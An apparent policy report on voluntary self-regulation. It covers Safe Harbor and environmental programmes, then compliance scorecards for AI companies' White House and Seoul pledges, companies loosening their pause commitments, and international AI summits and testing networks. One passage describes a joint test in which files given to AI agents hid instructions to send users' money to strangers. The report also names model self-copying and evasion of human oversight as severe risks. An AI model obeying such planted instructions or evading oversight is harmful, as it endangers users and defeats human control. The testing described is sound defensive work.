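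Compliance had improved in some respects by 2013, when more than 90 percent of members offered a public privacy policy, although over 30 percent still didn't say who would handle a complaint. Cloud computing companies complied better than most. They often sign detailed contracts with business customers, who are better placed than ordinary consumers to question a provider's practices. The Federal Trade Commission also became more active after the European Commission demanded changes in late 2013, and settled with 12 more companies in January 2014 and 13 in August 2015.

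On 6 October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck the scheme down because the European Commission had never properly established that the United States protected data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, not because companies had broken their promises. The case began when Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's data transfers after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The principles bound only the companies that signed, which had to disregard them when they conflicted with American national security requirements. Europeans also had no effective way to challenge the surveillance in court.

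The judges who struck down Safe Harbor said they did not need to examine the content of its principles. Full compliance by every member would not have changed the ruling, because no company could promise how the National Security Agency would behave. An AI developer is in a similar position if it promises to limit how its models are used but a government can order it to make exceptions.

### Auditors, expulsion and inspectors

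In *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier evaluations covering more than 30,000 firms. They found that participants did not improve more than non-participants overall, and that programmes in which members monitored themselves did particularly badly. Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise, but it can't remove a selection effect that the original researchers missed.

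ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment, uses outside auditors. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Michael Toffel studied thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted those with better environmental records, which improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care had neither attracted better performers nor improved its members' performance. Auditing may therefore help in two ways, by deterring firms that only want the label and by getting the others to keep improving.

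*The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, a later review of schemes that certify goods and services as sustainable, is less encouraging. It identifies 37 relevant studies, of which 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Only 6 of those 14 found any environmental or social benefit. These schemes usually involve outside certifiers, so certification alone is not enough to ensure such benefits.

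Safe Harbor illustrates one way outside auditing can fail. Of the 206 organisations that falsely claimed membership in 2008, 36 had a private certifier that also listed them as members. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it checks has little reason to check them carefully. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves open who will choose its auditors, and on this evidence that choice could matter as much as the promise to have an auditor.

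There is little evidence on expulsion because programmes rarely use it. The chemical association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but it had not removed any when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. Active members may also have a reason to tolerate idle ones. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that active members of the Climate Challenge tolerated idle ones rather than quit, because leaving would have attracted attention and might have ended the agreement.

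Inspectors with legal powers have a better record. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using data from 1993 to 2003. Some facilities had promised to look for and report their own violations, which could earn them lower penalties. Short and Toffel compared them with similar facilities that had made no such promise, to find out when the promise led to better compliance with the law.

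Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that a direct threat weakens a company's own sense that it ought to comply. The threat may also bring in companies that had no intention of changing. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law, which most needed to improve, were also less likely to keep the promise.

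These results don't quite fit the prediction that a stronger regulatory threat produces more effort. A threat may get a firm to sign, but the firm will do the work only if regular inspection follows. The worst combination would be an ultimatum followed by inattention, which could easily happen when a company makes a pledge to head off a bill.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly argues that successful programmes face pressure from campaigners or a possible law and have impartial checks on compliance, often by outsiders. The better programmes also have a forum where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care later moved in this direction. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study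 finds pollution problems* (2002).

The American nuclear industry had combined these elements much earlier. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with a large reduction in the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The commission inspected both times and in one case ordered a shutdown.

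The operators had other reasons to cooperate. There were few of them, regulation limited competition between them, and an accident at any plant could have led the government to close the rest. Every nuclear operator in the country belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute and how much from the commission.

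## Scorecards: how far AI companies have kept their pledges

King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against factories' reported pollution. Nobody had comparable figures on AI safety when the White House collected its first pledges from AI companies in 2023. People who grade these companies therefore rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

### The White House commitments of 2023

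The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, which the signers intended to keep until regulation covered much the same issues. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. For the September signers, the White House changed this threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The text set no deadlines and did not assign anyone to check compliance.

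Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company gets a point if its documents show that it met the indicator, and no point if they fall short or the researchers found no relevant documents.

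| Commitment | Main promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Weight security | Protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
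| Outside reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling | Make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what each major new model can do, its limits and its safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Support safety teams and work on safety, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% |
| Public benefit | Apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |

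The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with four points (13 percent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average score for weight security is reported as both 17 and 23 percent because Palantir is scored in two ways. The lower average counts Palantir as a failure, which puts 11 companies at zero. The full table of scores gives Palantir all three points because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models and so has no such weights to protect. That leaves ten companies at zero.

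The same rule inflates the scores for labelling. Eight companies got full marks because they made no flagship model that generates sound or images. The other eight averaged about 84 percent. Inflection, a small developer, earned four of its 11 points under this rule. Without those four indicators, its score falls from 37 to 27 percent.

The public reporting commitment covers both a model's abilities and its dangers. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but only five published tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Publishing a model's abilities also advertises it, so companies would probably do so without a pledge. Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Cohere published some safety tests, but these didn't cover the severe dangers that the researchers required. The commitment also let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish.

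### One promise, from text to score

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and employees are well placed to copy them. The third commitment therefore includes "a robust insider threat detection program". Wang and colleagues turned this phrase into a score in four steps:

1. They made the phrase an indicator of its own, separate from the commitment's other promises about security.
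2. They set a criterion: the company must run such a programme for its own models or AI services.
3. They searched each company's papers, policies and model documentation, and used an AI search tool to look for more.
4. Two of the researchers scored the company independently, each giving a source and a quotation. The whole team discussed any disagreement.

Apart from Palantir, which got the point automatically, only Anthropic scored, because its security policy mentions an insider risk programme. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started. Salesforce offers insider threat detection to its customers but doesn't clearly say that it protects its own AI systems in the same way. For OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the researchers found no clear statement about the models they were scoring.

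Google and Microsoft very likely have someone watching for employees who steal secrets, so a zero here is better read as meaning that the company has not publicly said so about this model. Companies also have a fair reason to say little, since a detailed account of their security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. The others could presumably disclose as much without weakening their security.

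A company's score also depends on which model is assessed. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that the July text may not have covered. Microsoft lost a point because its report on Phi-4 contained no tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. Companies earned just over half the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time, so the actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. A gap of a few percentage points between two companies means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be explained by disagreement between the scorers.

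### What silence proves

Wang and colleagues concede that a company may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, and they write that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, called for disclosure. They still think it fair to score companies on public evidence, because the companies made their pledges in public and have said they support transparency.

They could have made a stronger reply. In the first commitment, the signers also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. These two commitments account for ten of the 30 indicators, and on those ten, a company that says nothing about a model the text covers has broken its pledge. The companies earned 89 of the 160 points available on those indicators, or 56 percent, compared with 52 percent on the other 20. So the objection is a good reason to distrust particular zeros, such as those for insider threats,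 but it doesn't explain the low average.

Asking the companies directly produced similar results. A year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less progress on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting.

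Scores based on disclosure can also be too generous. Another one-year review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, reported that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for outside reporting on the grounds that the scheme did cover such problems. The OpenAI document they cite dates from 2023, so a later change to the scheme doesn't seem to explain the difference.

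Such disputes are hard to settle because the promise is vague. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that even a bounty that leaves out many problems with models "arguably complies". Bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Scorers could give all three companies a point or none of them, depending on how strictly they read the promise.

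A published test may also have been done poorly. An OpenAI whistleblower said that the company squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming are based on its report on a different model, o1, so they don't contradict the whistleblower's account. But readers of this kind of scorecard could learn that a company had rushed its tests only if the company said so. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for good steps even when the companies' other conduct worked against those steps. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

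Even a perfect score wouldn't cover the most important decision, which is whether to release a model. Soon after the first signing, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect that decision. A company could find a serious danger, publish it and release the model anyway without losing points.

Disclosure can also improve much faster than conduct. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, scores developers on 100 indicators. Its average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to report on themselves. Many companies had disclosed previously private information in those seven months, but they had not transformed how they built models.

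### Credit for what companies already did

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, while those that signed in September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think this is more likely because the commitments suited the first group's existing practices than because that group had more time to publish, since both groups had at least 15 months. If they are right, the gap is largely a selection effect.

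The early group's lead comes from six large or well-funded developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74 percent, while Inflection, the seventh company in the group, scored 37 percent, lower than most of the September signers. The six also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership earned each of them two points for sharing information, but that explains only about 7 percentage points of their lead over the other ten companies, which averaged 41 percent.

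Ee and O'Brien thought the forum's launch, five days after the first signing, lent weight to the commitments. The four companies that launched it can hardly have planned a new organisation in five days, so they must have started before the signing. Talks with the White House may have encouraged them, or the forum and the pledge may both have been responses to the same public worry about AI.

Some of the evidence that companies kept their pledges is older than the pledges themselves. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a document from 2019. Microsoft helped found the main standards group for labelling digital content in 2021. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got their points for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public contest in August 2023, the month before they signed. These companies did comply, but the pledges can't have caused actions they had already taken.

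A few of the points on the scorecards are more likely to reflect a real effect of the pledges. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they let the body now called CAISI test their models from August 2024. All 16 companies joined that body's consortium on safety standards. These steps came after the first signing and closely match the promises. But the government created the testing body and invited companies to work with it, so the invitation may have mattered more than the pledge.

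To make such questions easier to answer, Wang and colleagues recommend that signers report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment. They single out Anthropic's public page, which lists the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page would be more useful if it also gave the date each practice began.

### The promise made in Seoul

The White House pledges left companies to decide what to do about a dangerous model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) now lists 20 companies, the latest added in February 2025.

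*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) quotes the main terms. Each company promised to assess its models' risks, including before release, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a frontier safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

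The promise to publish is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. xAI's was only a draft, which the company said it would finish within three months but did not finish until August.

Twelve was still the total in December 2025, so companies that missed the deadline had mostly not caught up. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, names six signers with no framework:

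- 01.AI
- Inflection
- MiniMax
- Mistral
- the Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu

The other two are harder to classify. IBM summarised how it already governs AI without saying how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Not counting them as failures would reduce the total from eight to six.

Mistral's and Zhipu's failures matter more than Inflection's and IBM's, because Mistral and Zhipu were much closer to the frontier. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before Inflection signed, and IBM was not competing to build the most capable models. Of the original 16 signers, ten had published a framework by December 2025, as had two of the four that joined later.

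Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that none of the three Chinese signers of the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published a safety framework. Chinese developers may do more testing than they disclose. DeepSeek, which did not sign, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or help with cyberattacks, but has not published the results. A survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk tests.

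Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework. A covered company that publishes one now may be obeying the law rather than keeping its promise, so simple counts of published frameworks after about December 2025 are not much use for judging whether companies kept the promise.

### When companies rewrite their own rules

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, well before the Seoul summit. In it, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models' abilities.

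The policy appears to have affected Anthropic's actions in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. Zhang and colleagues note that it released the model with stronger security for the weights and stronger defences against jailbreaks. Staff had written the rule before they knew which model would trigger it, so this is better evidence of an effect than anything on the White House scorecard. But Anthropic had narrowed the rule the week before the release, so the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

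In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under its new policy, it would delay a model only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would carry on and the world might be no safer. In the same policy, it also promised to report regularly to the public on the risks of its models.

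METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows in steps too small to make anyone stop. A threshold guards against this if the company doesn't change it.

OpenAI made a narrower change. Its framework of December 2023 allowed no exception for what other companies did. In April 2025 it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could achieve less. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had changed and that a looser rule would not add much to the risk. It would then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

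When companies published frameworks for the Paris deadline, critics were already complaining about disclaimers that would let a company relax its rules if others did worse.

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their policies openly, which in Guzman and Meyer's terms looks like an attempt to change a rule rather than cheat on it. Their reasoning is not absurd, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if several others are close behind. But they also had rivals in 2023, when they adopted these policies. A promise to pause requires almost no sacrifice while a company's models are far from the threshold, and a large one just when the promise is supposed to apply. Based on the worked example of the formal models, we would expect a firm to drop the promise at about that point.

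Anthropic's new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. The company could reply that each signer sets its own thresholds and may define them by how much danger its model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. But the promise would then weaken whenever a competitor behaves badly. Neither revision changes the count of published frameworks, because a company that loosens its framework still has one.

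### Grades from experts, and the missing non-signers

An expert who reads a framework can notice such changes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has outside experts grade each company for its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff first gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks and information sharing, and sent the companies a questionnaire.

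| Company | Grade | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed (as Google) | Signed (as Google) |
| Meta | D | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | D | Did not sign | Signed |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D | Did not sign | Signed |
| DeepSeek | D | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Did not sign | Did not sign |

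Experts can catch problems that a yes-or-no indicator misses, such as a weak test or a loophole. But their grades are harder to check, because two readers can reasonably weigh the same evidence differently. The institute's views also influence the index, since it chooses the questions. Like Wang and colleagues' study, the index depends heavily on what companies disclose.

The index graded safety in general, not compliance with the pledges, but it includes companies that did not sign them. The three best grades went to companies that signed both pledges. Meta, which also signed both, got the same grade as DeepSeek, which signed neither. Zhipu signed at Seoul and did no better than DeepSeek. The table is at most weak evidence that signing alone achieves little, because the companies also differ in wealth, nationality and much else. DeepSeek and Alibaba had also signed the Chinese industry pledge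 of December 2024, so their grades don't show how companies without any pledge perform.

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that signed the White House commitments, so they can't say whether the signers' 53 percent is higher than what a similar company would have scored without signing. xAI and Mistral never signed, so they would be the obvious comparisons, and someone could score both on the same 30 indicators. But two companies would make a very small comparison group, and both were young. xAI had announced itself only nine days before the first companies signed. Both also signed the Seoul commitments during the period that the scores cover.

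## What states have done with non-binding AI agreements

Governments have been more selective than the leading AI companies about which pledges they sign. The United States, Britain and China have each endorsed one AI summit declaration and declined to endorse another, so we can compare the texts they accepted with the ones they refused.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The EU and the 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or their developers fail to control them. The governments agreed to study these risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ by country, but none agreed to restrict a model.

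Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were more specific. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which China did not sign, described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to a group that wants chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

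The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The signers at the AI Action Summit (2025) only "note the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits, and the only AI risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". China signed this time, while the United States and Britain declined for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address hard questions about national security.

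All three endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. More countries endorsed it after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and the Indian foreign ministry now lists 90 countries. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and "risk" doesn't appear. The table's count for Paris comes from Climate Action.

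| Summit | Endorsed by | US | UK | China | What signers undertook on dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | To study the risks together and write national policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | To develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and two organisations | No | No | Yes | Almost nothing; they noted earlier commitments |
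| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing; they recognised the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry |

The two declarations with the most signers therefore contain the weakest commitments. Weaker promises may have attracted the extra signers, but other changes could also explain the increase. France and India wanted to talk about investment, energy and poorer countries' access to AI, and the United States changed administrations between signing in Seoul and endorsing the New Delhi text. Britain's reason for refusing to sign in Paris also suggests that vaguer wording can deter a government from signing. Bletchley and Seoul offer a cleaner comparison, because a group of about the same size took on a more precise task in Seoul and China dropped out, though China may have had reasons unrelated to the wording.

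Signing didn't constrain states much. The United States signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, but President Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety in January 2025. China's first binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, three months before Bletchley, so the declaration can't have caused them.

### The network of institutes

At Bletchley, governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and in November 2024 a group of public bodies that test AI founded one. China is not among its ten members, which, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

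The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in 2024. The second compared how well models' safeguards work in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks.

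In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the Singaporean part. The institutes assembled 158 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, and two other models marked each attempt pass or fail before people checked the verdicts.

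Seah and colleagues identify the agents only as Model A and Model B. They write that the institutes cared less about the results than about learning how to run such tests. That is a reasonable aim for a young science, but it also means that neither developer had to answer publicly for its model, and no government had to decide how to respond to a bad score.

Members that took part had different roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of all three tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the 158 tasks, on phishing and impersonation, and Kenyan staff are credited as authors. But there is no record that Kenya ran a model in any test. There is none for Canada either, which is a wealthy country, so national wealth doesn't explain the difference. Both countries may have preferred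 not to run models. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenyan staff, who had no control over the judges, were best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili.

The United States became less involved in this work. The reports on the second and third tests each list nine members, and the United States is not among them, although Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources records that an American delegation attended the July 2025 meeting. In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". Britain became the coordinator, and the United States remained a member.

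Since then the network has mostly written guidance. Early in 2026 its members published points of agreement, for instance that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that a first full guide would follow later in the year. It covers matters such as how hard an evaluator should try to draw out a model's best performance, which can change results greatly. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues still counted only three published joint tests.

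The members have found it easiest to agree on shared methods, which a doubtful member can accept without accepting any view of how dangerous AI is. Guzman and Meyer's theory would predict this. The network probably deserves credit for the language work, since no single institute employs native speakers of Farsi, Korean and Kiswahili. It has not agreed on a result that would oblige a member to act, though the Seoul thresholds were supposed to provide one.

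### Reports to the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct had no monitoring when the seven governments issued it in 2023. They asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to provide it, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a public questionnaire for companies. The questions cover seven areas, from risk assessment and security to labelling AI-generated content.

By April 2025, 19 organisations had replied. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Japanese telecoms firms and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and Chinese companies did not report in that first wave. A year later the total had risen only to 25.

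According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the companies found the exercise useful for working out who was responsible for what inside the firm. The same review found that disclosure of training data was inconsistent, and that companies that sell to other businesses often share safety information only with their clients. In an outside review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) credit the flexible format with bringing in many kinds of organisation. But according to the summary of their findings in *Unmitigated?* (2026), the answers were high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify.

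The reports are also hard to interpret as evidence, since some may describe work that companies do because European law requires it. Hersey (2025) observed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies often named EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, with a simpler form and separate questions for developers and for firms that only use AI. More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, promised to complete it. Anthropic and Google, which had reported in 2025, were not on the list the OECD (2026) published at the launch, though they could still report later. The new form still doesn't ask companies which risks they face or which safeguard addresses each risk. *Unmitigated?* points out that a company could therefore complete it without naming a single risk.

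Companies have little tangible reason to submit better reports. The OECD lists them under a Hiroshima "brand", but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. A report also doesn't count as compliance with any other scheme. Companies therefore risk very little by submitting a false or empty report. An honest report also carries very little risk, which may be why companies were willing to take part.

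Governments outside the G7 can join a Friends Group, which Japan launched in 2024 for countries that support the aims of the Hiroshima process, and organisations can join a Partners' Community. CAIDP, an advocacy group in the Partners' Community, reports on its page *Hiroshima AI Process* that ten organisations joined in October 2025 and that the Friends Group adopted an action plan in March 2026. The Friends Group is a very light form of partner status that gives members meetings and contacts but no duty to legislate. Unlike India's adherence to the missile guidelines, good conduct in the group doesn't lead to a seat among the governments that wrote the rules, so membership is unlikely to change a reluctant government's laws.

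### Signature without ratification

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, and its history shows why governments often prefer a declaration. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it were Latin American, and none were from Africa or South or Southeast Asia. China did not take part in the negotiations.

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. By the end of 2025, more than a dozen governments had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the EU had signed as a body. None had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to enter into force.

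Signing such a treaty is an intermediate commitment that carries a small legal duty. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it doesn't intend to join, but it need not carry out the treaty's terms. Governments often sign because signing is quick and the executive can usually do it alone, whereas ratification may need parliament's approval. The Biden administration signed the AI convention four months before leaving office, and the Senate never voted on it.

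Some signers behave as if they had ratified, but this is difficult to interpret because states may sign agreements they would have followed anyway. In 1996 the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, and the Senate rejected it three years later. The United States did not test in those years, but it had already stopped testing in 1992, so its restraint may not have resulted from signing.

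Even if fully ratified, the convention would bind governments only loosely on AI. It requires parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party may apply the treaty's duties to private companies or choose other measures for them. The treaty excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it is high in obligation but low in precision and delegation. The Seoul thresholds, had governments agreed on them, would probably affect frontier developers more than this treaty.

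### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China, the two countries with frontier developers, have also held direct talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but didn't say what these would be. In its own account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

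US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

A spoken promise can still matter if both leaders meant it, but each government can describe the agreement in its own way, and lower-level officials have no common wording to work from. "Human control" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person switched the system on. The incident channel is more promising because it requires a specific act at a specific time, and each side would know whether the other had used it. Neither side gives up a capability by reporting an accident, though the admission may be embarrassing.

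### Certifying countries instead of companies

None of these agreements offers a state anything it would lose by misbehaving. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to change that by attaching trade to a state's record of oversight. Their scheme has four parts:

1. States create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
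2. The organisation certifies whole jurisdictions. It examines whether a government regulates its developers properly and leaves the individual companies and models to that government.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction.
4. They may also stop exports of specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

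The scheme is modeled partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose supervision it finds inadequate. So an airline that wants to fly to New York has a reason to press its own government for better inspectors. AI companies that export would have a similar reason to want a competent regulator at home. The scheme also offers a valuable benefit that members could withdraw, which is what made EU conditions effective before accession.

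A scheme in which certified states ban AI-related imports from uncertified ones would be hard to start. Suppose proper oversight costs a country 10 a year, and losing every foreign market for its AI-related goods would cost it 20. If certified states make up 30 percent of those markets, staying out costs the country only 6, so it stays out. It would join only once they made up more than half. The first members would therefore have to be large economies, and they would bear the cost of the bans before other countries had enough reason to join.

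Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the import ban. An aircraft lands at a known airport, but inspectors cannot tell by looking at a car part whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design it. AI now contributes to so many products that a strict ban would cover much of world trade. A ban on AI services alone would be easier to apply but easier to avoid. Excluded exporters could also bring cases under world trade rules, and the certified states would have to show that they were protecting safety rather than their own industries.

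The power of the United States and China is probably the bigger obstacle. An organisation that certified honestly might have to fail one of them. Many members rely on American or Chinese models and would hurt themselves by shutting those models out, so the threat to do so might not be believable. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which would give a government a reason to move its riskiest work under military control.

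Poorer countries could lose access because they can't afford a regulator, even if they build nothing dangerous. The Financial Action Task Force's experience suggests that many governments would pass the required laws but not apply them, unless the organisation examined results from the beginning.

The export controls look more practical than the import ban. Advanced chips are physical objects, and only a few companies in a few countries can make them or the machines used to produce them, so a small group of governments could run the controls without waiting for a large club to form. But those governments already restrict chip exports on their own terms, and certification would oblige them to allow sales to a rival that met the standard.

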